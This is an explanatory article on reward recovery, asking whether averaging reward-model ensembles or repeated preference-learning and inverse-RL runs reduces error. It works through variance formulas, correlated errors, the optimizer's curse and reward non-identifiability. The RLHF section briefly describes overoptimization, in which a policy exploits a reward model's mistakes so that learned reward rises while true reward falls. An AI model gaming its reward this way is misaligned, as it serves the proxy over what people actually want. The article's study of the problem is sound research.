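# Do reward-model ensembles and repeated training runs make recovered rewards more reliable?

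## What does it mean to recover a reward, and why do repeated runs disagree?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each state, action or outcome. For many tasks, nobody can write this function down. Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one, for example, but few could give a formula for summary quality. Researchers therefore estimate the function from data. They can use people's choices between alternatives, or they can watch an agent that already pursues the goal and infer which reward would explain its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both methods are forms of reward recovery, and both produce a reward model, a trained function that gives a numerical score to a state, an action or a text.

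Two copies of a reward model trained on the same data will usually score some things differently. A common proposal is to train several times and average the scores. A run is one complete training with its own random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores are combined into one, and each model in it is a member. How much averaging helps depends on the kind of error. Run-specific error changes with the seed, so it may cancel in the average. Shared error remains because every run has the same data, base model or assumptions. There is a good deal of work on ensembles of preference-trained reward models, but very little on repeated runs of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

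### Rewards from preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. To turn such choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through hidden strengths: each item has a strength p > 0, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a reward r gives

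$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two items with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an item whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). For a single pair, −log P is 0.31 if the chosen item's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

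For language models the items are answers to a prompt. The usual design, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, is a pretrained base model with a small reward head on top that outputs the score. The simplest way to use the result is best-of-n: sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and changes the language model itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write its objective as

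$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}})$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training (the policy) and π_sft the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and λ sets the price of moving. Best-of-n moves little: its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1.8 for n = 16. The penalty keeps the policy near familiar ground but does not correct the reward model's mistakes. A policy that moves far enough can find and exploit them, and then the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. That is overoptimization.

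### Rewards from behaviour

IRL starts from an environment and the behaviour of an agent in it, and asks which reward would make that behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a condition that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in 2000. A policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

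Here P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy and under action a, and γ discounts later rewards. In each state, the left side compares the long-run value of following the agent's policy with that of taking action a instead. The inequalities define a region of rewards, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Because several rewards explain the same data equally well, a problem called non-identifiability, an IRL algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them.

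Max-margin IRL chooses the reward that scores the observed agent, the "expert", furthest above rival policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of state features, the algorithm finds weights, of limited size, that maximize the expert's lead over the strongest rival so far. It then derives a new policy from that reward, adds it to the rivals and repeats until the lead is negligible. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models. Their expert was a model that RLHF had made less toxic, and the inferior examples came from the same model before RLHF. They froze the base model and trained only a linear layer to score the expert's text higher. This version of IRL is close to preference learning, because each pair of expert and inferior texts works like a comparison whose winner is known in advance.

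Maximum-entropy IRL assumes instead that the expert is noisy. In its simplest version, for an environment without chance events, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its total reward, so a slightly worse trajectory is only somewhat less likely. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the model's predicted average features match the expert's. Many distributions over trajectories would match them, but the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. When there are only two trajectories to choose from, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, with total rewards in place of r(A) and r(B).

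### Where chance enters

A reward head has no pretrained weights, so training starts it from random numbers. Training also shuffles the data. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* by training BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times. They trained text classifiers rather than reward models, but the design is similar: a pretrained base and a random final layer, here 0.0006% of the parameters. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.069 across all combinations of seeds. The standard deviation was 0.066 when only the data order varied and 0.067 when only the initialization varied.

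So removing one source of randomness leaves almost all of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same pattern for the pretraining of small language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent, the standard deviation with both seeds varying would be larger than 0.0082. A small disturbance anywhere seems to be enough to change the course of training, so varying either seed gives an ensemble most of the available variety.

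*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports how much a preference-trained reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, varies between runs. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.011 across five seeds, and 0.004 across five runs with one fixed seed, where only effects such as rounding on parallel hardware could differ. On the benchmark's Ties portion, which tests sensitivity to similar answers, the figures were 0.072 and 0.008. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A reward model's overall score can therefore be stable across seeds while its judgement of close cases varies much more.

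Researchers sometimes add variation on purpose. Christiano and colleagues trained each member of their ensemble on comparisons drawn at random, with replacement, from the full set, so each member missed more than a third of them. In IRL, some resampling is already present because the demonstrations are a sample of what the expert might have done. Joselowitz and colleagues drew a new set of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500 in each epoch.

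The recovered reward also depends on when training stops. The same IRL study obtained 60 distinct reward models, one from each epoch of a single training run. Eight of them classified toxicity about equally well (F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, above 0.80) but differed in how strongly they rewarded clean text or punished toxic text. Because all 60 models come from one run, they don't show how much independent IRL runs would differ.

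The pretraining of the base model is another source of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and trained five preference-based reward models from each copy. On held-out summary comparisons, the 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. On text unlike their training data they disagreed, and they disagreed more when their pretraining seeds differed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) had already found that the pretraining seed affects results outside reward modelling. On a measure of gender bias, the averages for each pretraining seed had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference.

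Eisenstein and colleagues distinguish finetune ensembles, whose members start from one pretrained model and differ only in the seed used for reward training, from pretrain ensembles, whose members also differ in pretraining seed. This choice determines which errors are shared and which are run-specific. An error that comes from one pretrained model is shared by every member of a finetune ensemble, so adding members won't reduce it, but in a pretrain ensemble it affects only one member. Few groups can afford to pretrain repeatedly, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models from ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes in the Pythia family, on which Joselowitz and colleagues ran IRL.

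### Harmless and harmful differences

Two reward models can give different numbers and still want the same thing. Suppose four runs score three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt, with these invented numbers:

| Run | Scores of A, B, C | Probability that A beats B | Best-of-3 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 73% | A |
| 2 | 7, 6, 5 | 73% | A |
| 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 88% | A |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | 27% | B |

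Run 2 adds 5 to every answer's score. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on differences between scores, so runs 1 and 2 fit preference data equally well. This holds even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Run 3 doubles the scores, which makes the model's predictions more confident but keeps the order of the answers. In RLHF, this has the same effect as halving λ. Adding a constant or rescaling by a positive factor cannot turn run 4 into run 1, and a policy trained on run 4 would learn to prefer a different answer.

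IRL has the same division between harmless and harmful differences. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. In their example, a reward of (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. A harmful difference can arise when an agent reaches a fork with the right-hand exit blocked and goes left rather than straight on. Rewards of (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, 2) for left, straight and right both explain that choice. If the right-hand exit is unblocked, left is best under the first reward and right is best under the second.

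Harmless differences between members can still distort an ensemble's combined score. If one member's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum over members will be that member's score. Christiano and colleagues normalized each member's scores before averaging, while Eisenstein and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* add a small penalty in training that keeps scores centred near zero.

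Raw disagreement in scores is therefore weak evidence of anything. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on preference data, all on top of one frozen model, and found that the variance of their scores for the same answer was typically above 3. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair also varied substantially across heads, so added constants cannot explain all of the disagreement. Differences of scale could still explain part of it, as runs 1 and 3 illustrate. The heads were linear and trained side by side for half an epoch, and for a linear head the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. Longer training would probably have made the heads agree more closely on the training pairs, so some of the spread may be left over from their random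 initialization.

### What gets averaged, and what counts as success

"Averaging" can refer to more than one operation. An ensemble usually averages reward scores. Each member scores the answer, and a formula called the aggregation rule combines the scores. Weight averaging merges the members' parameters into one model before scoring. Averaging scores and averaging weights give identical results for linear heads on the same frozen features, but generally not for whole networks.

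The third operation, which comes later in the pipeline, is to train several policies and average their results. This leaves the reward unchanged and only gives a steadier estimate of its effects. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a behavioural measure, the dependence gap, for three seeds under each of two reward objectives. The values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under one objective and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the other. The spread between runs exceeded the difference between the objectives, so a comparison of one run from each could have shown a larger gap under either objective.

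A recovery method is reliable if its runs agree with each other, and valid if its result is close to the true reward, ignoring harmless shifts and rescalings. If five runs all give long answers two undeserved points, the method is reliable but invalid, and averaging the runs doesn't remove the error. If the runs instead scatter widely around the true reward, the method is unreliable, but their average may be quite close to it.

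Researchers can check reliability, or whether repeated runs agree, by training again. To check validity, or whether the recovered reward is right, they need a true reward to compare it with, and they mostly have to supply a stand-in. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their tests with a program that answered preference queries according to the task's actual reward. Joselowitz and colleagues tried to recover a toxicity classifier that they had used for RLHF themselves. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their results with a larger reward model, but it had learned from the same preference data as the small ones and might have shared their errors, so they also had a separate language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. Experiments on ensembles and on repeated IRL need to test both reliability and validity.

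## How much variance can averaging remove in principle?

Suppose that M runs of a reward model each score the same answer x. The score from run m has three parts:

$$r_m(x) = r^*(x) + b(x) + u_m(x)$$

Here r\* is the true reward, b is the error shared by all runs, and u_m is the error specific to run m. If b is the average error over all possible seeds, then u_m averages zero over those seeds, and drawing the seeds independently makes the u's independent. Each u_m has variance s². The same split works for preference-trained reward models and for rewards recovered by IRL, provided all runs use the same zero point and scale.

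### The variance formula

The average of the M scores has the error b + (u₁ + … + u_M)/M. A sum of M independent errors has variance Ms², and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², which leaves s²/M. Because the u's average zero, the cross term disappears when the total error is squared, so

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}$$

Averaging removes a fraction 1 − 1/M of the run-specific variance and none of the shared error. With b = 0.5 and s² = 1, for example:

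| Members | Run-specific variance left | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.26 |

Averaging five runs removes 80% of the run-specific variance, and adding another five removes only half of what is left. In this example, averaging cannot reduce the error below 0.25, however many runs are used.

Language models follow a similar curve. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports the loss from averaging the raw outputs of K models, each with 300 million parameters and trained on the same text with a different seed. A single model had a loss of 3.57. As K grew, the loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.34, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. The limit includes the unpredictability of text and the models' shared error, and averaging can reduce neither. The result suggests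 that the 1/M rule is a fair guide to neural networks that differ only in their seeds, though these were not reward models.

### Correlated errors

The same result can be written in terms of correlation, which is often easier to compare across experiments. Take many answers to one prompt. The shared error varies from answer to answer, with variance B², and any constant part of it is harmless. One member's error then has variance B² + s². Two members have the b part in common, so the correlation between their errors is

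$$\rho = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + s^2}$$

and the fraction of the original error variance that remains after averaging is

$$\frac{B^2 + s^2/M}{B^2 + s^2} = \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{M}$$

| Error correlation ρ | Left with 5 members | Left with 20 members | Left with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five members to twenty removes only another 6% of the original variance. Keeping five members but lowering the correlation to 0.2 would remove another 32%.

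Tumer and Ghosh, in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, derive the same factor for classifiers, where it multiplies the part of the error rate that the best possible classifier would avoid. They tested it with small neural networks that identified four underwater objects from sonar signals. Errors from two runs with the same type of network and the same input features had correlations between 0.77 and 0.89. By the formula, averaging seven networks at a correlation of 0.89 leaves 91% of the avoidable error. The measured error rate fell only from 7.47% for single networks to 7.11% for averages of seven.

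Changing the input features helped much more than changing the seed, which added little variety to the networks' errors in that experiment. When networks of the same type used different features, their errors had correlations of −0.06 or −0.21, depending on the type. For one type, single networks had error rates of 6.79% with one set of features and 10.94% with the other, while averaging seven networks drawn from both sets gave 3.42%.

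Tumer and Ghosh also allow each member to have its own bias, and biases that point in different directions can partly cancel. This could help an ensemble built from different datasets or base models. If the runs repeat one recipe with new seeds, they all have the same bias b, and averaging does not remove it.

### Why agreement between members is not enough

The members' scores alone are not enough to estimate ρ. The difference between two members' scores for the same answer is u₁ − u₂, because r\* and b cancel. The spread of the scores therefore gives an estimate of s² but no information about b.

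The correlation between the members' scores doesn't reveal how much error they share either, because two good reward models will agree when both track the true reward. The following invented ensembles would be indistinguishable from their scores alone. The shared error is assumed to be uncorrelated with the true reward.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true reward | 9 | 6 |
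| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 3 |
| Variance of the run-specific error | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two members' scores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.75 |
| Error variance of one member | 1 | 4 |
| Error variance of a five-member average | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Each member's scores have a total variance of 10 in both ensembles, and members disagree by the same amount, but averaging five members removes 80% of the error variance in A and 20% in B. To tell the two ensembles apart, a researcher has to subtract the true reward, or a trusted stand-in for it, from each member's score and correlate the remaining errors across members. Any errors in the stand-in enter every member's measured error and distort the estimate of ρ.

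Disagreement can still be a warning sign because it reveals run-specific error. Its usefulness depends on whether the answers with large s² also have large b. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between members' disagreement and their actual error in ensembles of language reward models finetuned from one base model.

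### Why noise matters more under optimization

So far the answers have been fixed before scoring. Best-of-n uses the scores to choose an answer, so it tends to choose one whose score is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is lower than the estimate on average, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased.

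Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the highest-scoring option's overrating averages zero or more. That option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so it is overrated by at least as much. The truly best option's overrating averages zero because its estimate is unbiased.

For a concrete case, take n equally good answers with true reward 0 and give each score independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is the largest of n draws, and its average is

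$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv$$

where f is the Gaussian density and F(v) is the probability that one draw is below v. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, are 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 16 draws, Quality America's *Control chart constants* put the average gap between the highest and the lowest at 3.532. By symmetry the highest is half of that above zero, so a single scorer overrates the best of 16 equally good answers by about 1.77.

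Averaging five independent scorers reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√5, or 0.45, so the average overrates its top-ranked answer by 1.77 × 0.45 = 0.79. A single scorer overrates its top-ranked answer by more than that even when choosing among only three answers.

Now suppose that the members have part of the noise in common. The average of five has a standard deviation of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5), and the overrating shrinks by that factor:

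| Error correlation ρ | Overrating, 5 members | Overrating, unlimited members | True reward of the winner if answers differ, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| 0.6 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| 1 (same as one scorer) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.25 |

An unlimited ensemble with an error correlation of 0.2 does no better here than five independent scorers.

The last column covers a case in which the 16 answers differ in quality, so the choice among them matters. If they were all equally good, only the winner's score would be misleading. Here the true rewards are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the averaged score adds noise of variance v. The winner's score then averages 1.77 × √(1 + v). Only a share 1/(1 + v) of a high score reflects true reward, so the winner's true reward averages 1.77/√(1 + v). A perfect scorer would reach 1.77, and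 a single noisy one reaches 1.25. Five independent members close about 70% of that gap, while five members with an error correlation of 0.6 close about 20%.

Choosing among more answers increases the overrating again. If the members' errors were independent, a five-member average would have to choose among more than 10,000 equally good answers before it overrated the winner by 1.77 again, but about 40 would be enough if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. These figures are probably optimistic for RLHF, which can steer a policy towards unfamiliar text, where both kinds of error may be larger than on the answers used to measure them.

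Errors shared by all the answers do not harm best-of-n selection. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an even chance of a high or a low estimate. If the estimates are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the estimates are always both high or both low, it is too high only 50% of the time, and the average overestimate is zero. Best-of-n is harmed by errors that differ between answers but recur in every ensemble member.

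### The loss of an averaged reward

The variance formula needs the true reward, but a related result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, −log P. If d is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one, this loss is

$$\ell(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d})$$

This function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere and lies above each of its tangents. If the members' differences are d₁, …, d_M, averaging their rewards gives the difference d̄, the mean of the d's. Draw the tangent to the loss curve at d̄. Each member's loss is at least the height of the tangent at its own d. The tangent is a straight line, so the average of those heights is its height at d̄, which is ℓ(d̄). Therefore

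$$\ell(\bar d) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(d_m)$$

On every pair, the averaged reward's loss is at most the members' average loss, and it is strictly lower unless all the members have the same difference d. Suppose two members have differences of 3 and −1. Their losses are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. The averaged reward has a difference of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

Had people preferred the other answer in that pair, the members' losses would have averaged 1.68 and the averaged reward's loss would have been 1.31. Averaging reduces the loss by 0.37 either way. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, prove that the two reductions are equal for every smooth, strictly convex loss whose slopes at d and −d add up to a constant, which for the Bradley-Terry loss is −1. A researcher can therefore calculate how much averaging reduces the loss without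 collecting new preferences, but needs them to calculate the loss that remains.

A similar guarantee holds for the simplest version of maximum-entropy IRL. Its loss on an observed trajectory is the logarithm of the sum of e^(total reward) over all possible trajectories, minus the observed trajectory's total reward. This loss is also convex in the reward, so averaging the rewards from several IRL runs gives a loss no higher than the runs' average loss.

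The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. If three members have reward differences of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, two of the three rank the pair correctly, but the average difference is −0.27, so the ensemble ranks it wrongly. The ensemble's loss is still below the members' average because the third member's loss is so large. A low loss on recorded preferences also doesn't mean the reward is right, since the people who gave the preferences may have had a bias that every member learned.

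### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact version of this result for squared error. For one answer with true reward r\* and mean score r̄,

$$(\bar r - r^*)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(r_m - r^*)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(r_m - \bar r)^2$$

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The right side contains the members' average squared error and the spread of their scores around the mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The identity follows from writing each member's error as (r̄ − r\*) + (r_m − r̄), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The identity also holds for weighted averages if the weights add up to one.

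The ambiguity decomposition holds for any set of scores, without assumptions about seeds or independence. Averaging it over independent runs gives the variance formula again. The members' average squared error is then b² + s², the average ambiguity is s²(1 − 1/M), and their difference is b² + s²/M.

If three ensemble members score an answer 1, 2 and 6 when the true reward is 2, their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, which average 5.67. The mean score is 3, so the ensemble's squared error is 1, and the ambiguity accounts for the difference of 4.67. The ensemble's error is much smaller than the members' average error, but larger than that of the second member, which was exactly right. If a researcher could identify the best member in advance, using it alone might be better than averaging. Usually nobody can, so the average member is the relevant comparison.

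If the scores stay the same but the true reward is 10, the ensemble's squared error becomes 49. The ambiguity is still 4.67 because it depends only on the scores. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that high ambiguity implies a large average error among the members, but low ambiguity does not imply a small one. A strongly biased ensemble may even have unusually low ambiguity, since its members can agree on the same wrong function far from their training data.

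Under the decomposition, making the members disagree more helps only if it raises the ambiguity by more than it raises their average error. Adding independent noise of variance t² to every member raises the ambiguity by t²(1 − 1/M) on average but raises the members' average error by t², so the ensemble's error rises by t²/M. More useful changes also have drawbacks. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that it is generally difficult to increase ambiguity without affecting the bias.

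Krogh and Vedelsby found this trade-off when they trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples. Withholding a different 40 examples from each network made the training sets less alike but also smaller, and the ensemble's error was the same as when every network had all 200. In other set-ups, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Resampling the preference data for each member of a reward-model ensemble involves the same trade-off, so its benefit has to be measured in each case.

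An ensemble can improve even when its members become somewhat less accurate individually. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, solved a simple linear model exactly and found that large ensembles do best with members that overfit their training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports the same for language models. Training each member for more epochs, with less of the regularization that prevents overfitting, lowered the estimated limit on a large ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27, although those settings were not the best for a single model. A researcher who tunes one reward model and then repeats it with new seeds may therefore miss the settings that suit the ensemble.

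## If many rewards explain the same behaviour, what does their average recover?

As the number of runs grows, their average approaches the true reward plus the shared error b. In IRL, b can be large even when every run fits the observed behaviour perfectly, because the behaviour may leave part of the reward open. Take an agent that always chooses A over B, in a setting where C was never on offer, and three runs with these invented results:

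| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Run 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 5 |

All three runs explain the agent's choice, and so does their average. But the average ranks C equal to B and below A, when C is really the best of the three. Judging by the spread of the runs, C's average score has a standard error of about 1.5. A hundred runs with the same spread would reduce that to about 0.26, but the average would only get closer to the value that the initialization and training method tend to produce. That value could easily be 0, and nothing in the data would move it towards C's true score of 5. A preference-trained reward model has the same problem if C never appears in a comparison, though the theorems below concern IRL.

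### Why the average still fits

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), call non-identifiability "degeneracy". Under their condition, a reward fits if following the agent's policy has at least as much long-run value as taking any alternative action. The difference in value is linear in the reward, so the difference under an average of M rewards is the average of the M differences. If none of those is negative, their average isn't either. The fitting rewards therefore form a convex set, and an average of fitting rewards always fits. A's value exceeds B's by 2, 1 and 3 in the three runs, and by 2 under the average reward. Because the average fits the original behaviour, no test on that behaviour can expose the mistake about C.

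A run that collapses to the zero reward, which fits any behaviour, does little harm because it only shrinks the average. Differences in scale cause more trouble. Rescaling a reward doesn't change behaviour, so run 1 could just as well have returned (200, 0, 300). The average would then be (68, 0, 99), and C would come out best because run 1's numbers happened to be large.

Normalizing the runs before averaging them still leaves C's rank undetermined. Amin and Singh put every reward on a scale where the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. On that scale, the average of the original three runs is (0.89, 0.31, 0.33), which ranks C slightly above B. Rescaling each run so that A beats B by exactly 1 instead gives (1, 0, −0.28), which ranks C below B. A stays above B under every convention because the data support that ranking, but C's rank depends on the choice of normalization, which has nothing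 to do with the agent.

### Agents whose choices are partly random

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. An agent that sometimes takes worse ones also reveals how much worse they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so it takes every action with some probability. They prove that the rewards which fit its policy π are exactly those of the form

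$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

where T(s'|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The function v can be anything at all. Whichever v one picks, it turns out to be the agent's value function under the resulting reward, that is, the total that the agent can expect from each state onwards.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n free numbers in the reward, one for each state.

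Averaging rewards of this form averages their v's and gives another reward of the same form, so the average fits here too. The scale is no longer free if λ is known, and the zero reward fits only an agent that chooses uniformly at random. But the policy still doesn't show how much of the agent's preference for an action comes from the immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

Suppose that an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 goes left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time. The long-run value of going left must then be higher by 1. Two runs could explain this as follows:

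| | Immediate reward, left minus right | Value of the next state, left minus right | Chance of going left | Chance of going left if both exits led to the same state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Run 2 | −8 | 10 | 73% | 0.03% |
| Average | −3.5 | 5 | 73% | 3% |

All three rows predict the observed behaviour exactly. If someone rebuilt the exits to lead to the same place, the average would be wrong whichever run was right.

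Agreement between runs would not show which explanation is correct. Cao and colleagues argue that the usual maximum-entropy formula for trajectories amounts to assuming a constant v, as if the agent were indifferent to future states. Runs based on this assumption would all return the reward in the first row, even if the agent dislikes going left and does so only for what comes afterwards.

### Potential shaping

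Some of this freedom is harmless. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell consider adding a bonus to every move from a state s to a state s':

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential, Φ, can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum of bonuses along a path, the Φ of each later state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. This "potential shaping" therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, only shaping and positive linear rescaling are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

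Runs 1 and 2 in the exits example lead to different predictions once the exits change, even though run 2 looks like a shaped version of run 1 because they differ only in v. A shaping bonus depends on where a move leads, so it changes when the left exit leads somewhere new. Run 2 instead gives the action "left" a fixed penalty, whose size depends on where the exit used to lead. Averaging rewards that depend only on states and actions can therefore leave the old environment's layout in the result.

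### When the average is the right answer

Averaging has a sound justification in Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every possible reward instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), begin with a prior, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour. They take the likelihood of an observed action a in state s to be proportional to

$$e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}$$

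where Q\* is the long-run value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods of all the observed actions, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior.

Now someone has to choose a policy without knowing which reward is true. In a known environment, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states. The weights are the discounted numbers of visits that the policy is expected to make, and they don't depend on the reward. With w for these weights,

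$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot R] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[R]$$

The policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it also minimizes the expected loss compared with the optimal policy for the true reward. Finding this policy therefore requires only the mean of the posterior distribution.

Suppose the three runs in the A, B, C example are the only possible rewards, that they are equally probable, and that C now becomes available. Choosing A loses 1 if run 1 is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.33. Choosing C loses 3 if run 2 is right and 4 if run 3 is right, so its expected loss is 2.33. Given these beliefs, A is the best choice, and it also has the highest average reward. But if the true reward is (1, 0, 5), A is worse than C. The theorem shows how to act under uncertainty about C, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

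It also assumes a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about expected reward. B and C both average 0, but B scores 0 in every run while C ranges from −2 to 3. A cautious agent would prefer B, but the average alone doesn't distinguish them. With medical decisions in mind, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that risk-averse imitation needs some measure of confidence in the reward. The spread of the posterior also shows where demonstrations are missing, which could guide the collection of more. It is therefore useful to keep the individual scores when averaging runs.

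### Why repeated runs are not automatically posterior samples

The mean of ten runs would approximate the posterior mean if the runs were draws from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir do average posterior samples, which they generate with an algorithm that moves through the space of rewards in small random steps. The algorithm always accepts a step if the new reward is more probable than the old one. Otherwise, it accepts the step with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's probability to the old one's. In the long run, it therefore visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

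Ordinary training has no such rule. It reduces a loss step by step and returns the point where it stops. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under one particular prior, if the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known. That algorithm solves a linear program, so if the program has a single solution, every run returns the same reward, however wide the posterior is.

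Repeated training runs of a neural network recover different rewards, but the initialization and the optimizer determine how often the runs end up in each region of reward space. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, a high reward in any one of three states explains the same policy. If the posterior gave each explanation a third of the probability but nine runs in ten landed on one of them, the average over runs would give that explanation too much weight, and more runs would not correct this.

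Repeated runs can work as posterior samples if C's score is a separate parameter that training never changes. Each run then returns a random draw from the initialization for C. The data contain no information about C, so its posterior is the same as its prior, provided that the prior treats C as independent of A and B. The runs are therefore posterior samples if the prior for C matches the initialization. Few people choose an initialization with that in mind, and in a neural network the scores share parameters, so training on A and B also changes C. Ramachandran and Amir instead choose the prior to suit the task. For example, they suggest a prior concentrated around zero for a task in which most states hardly matter.

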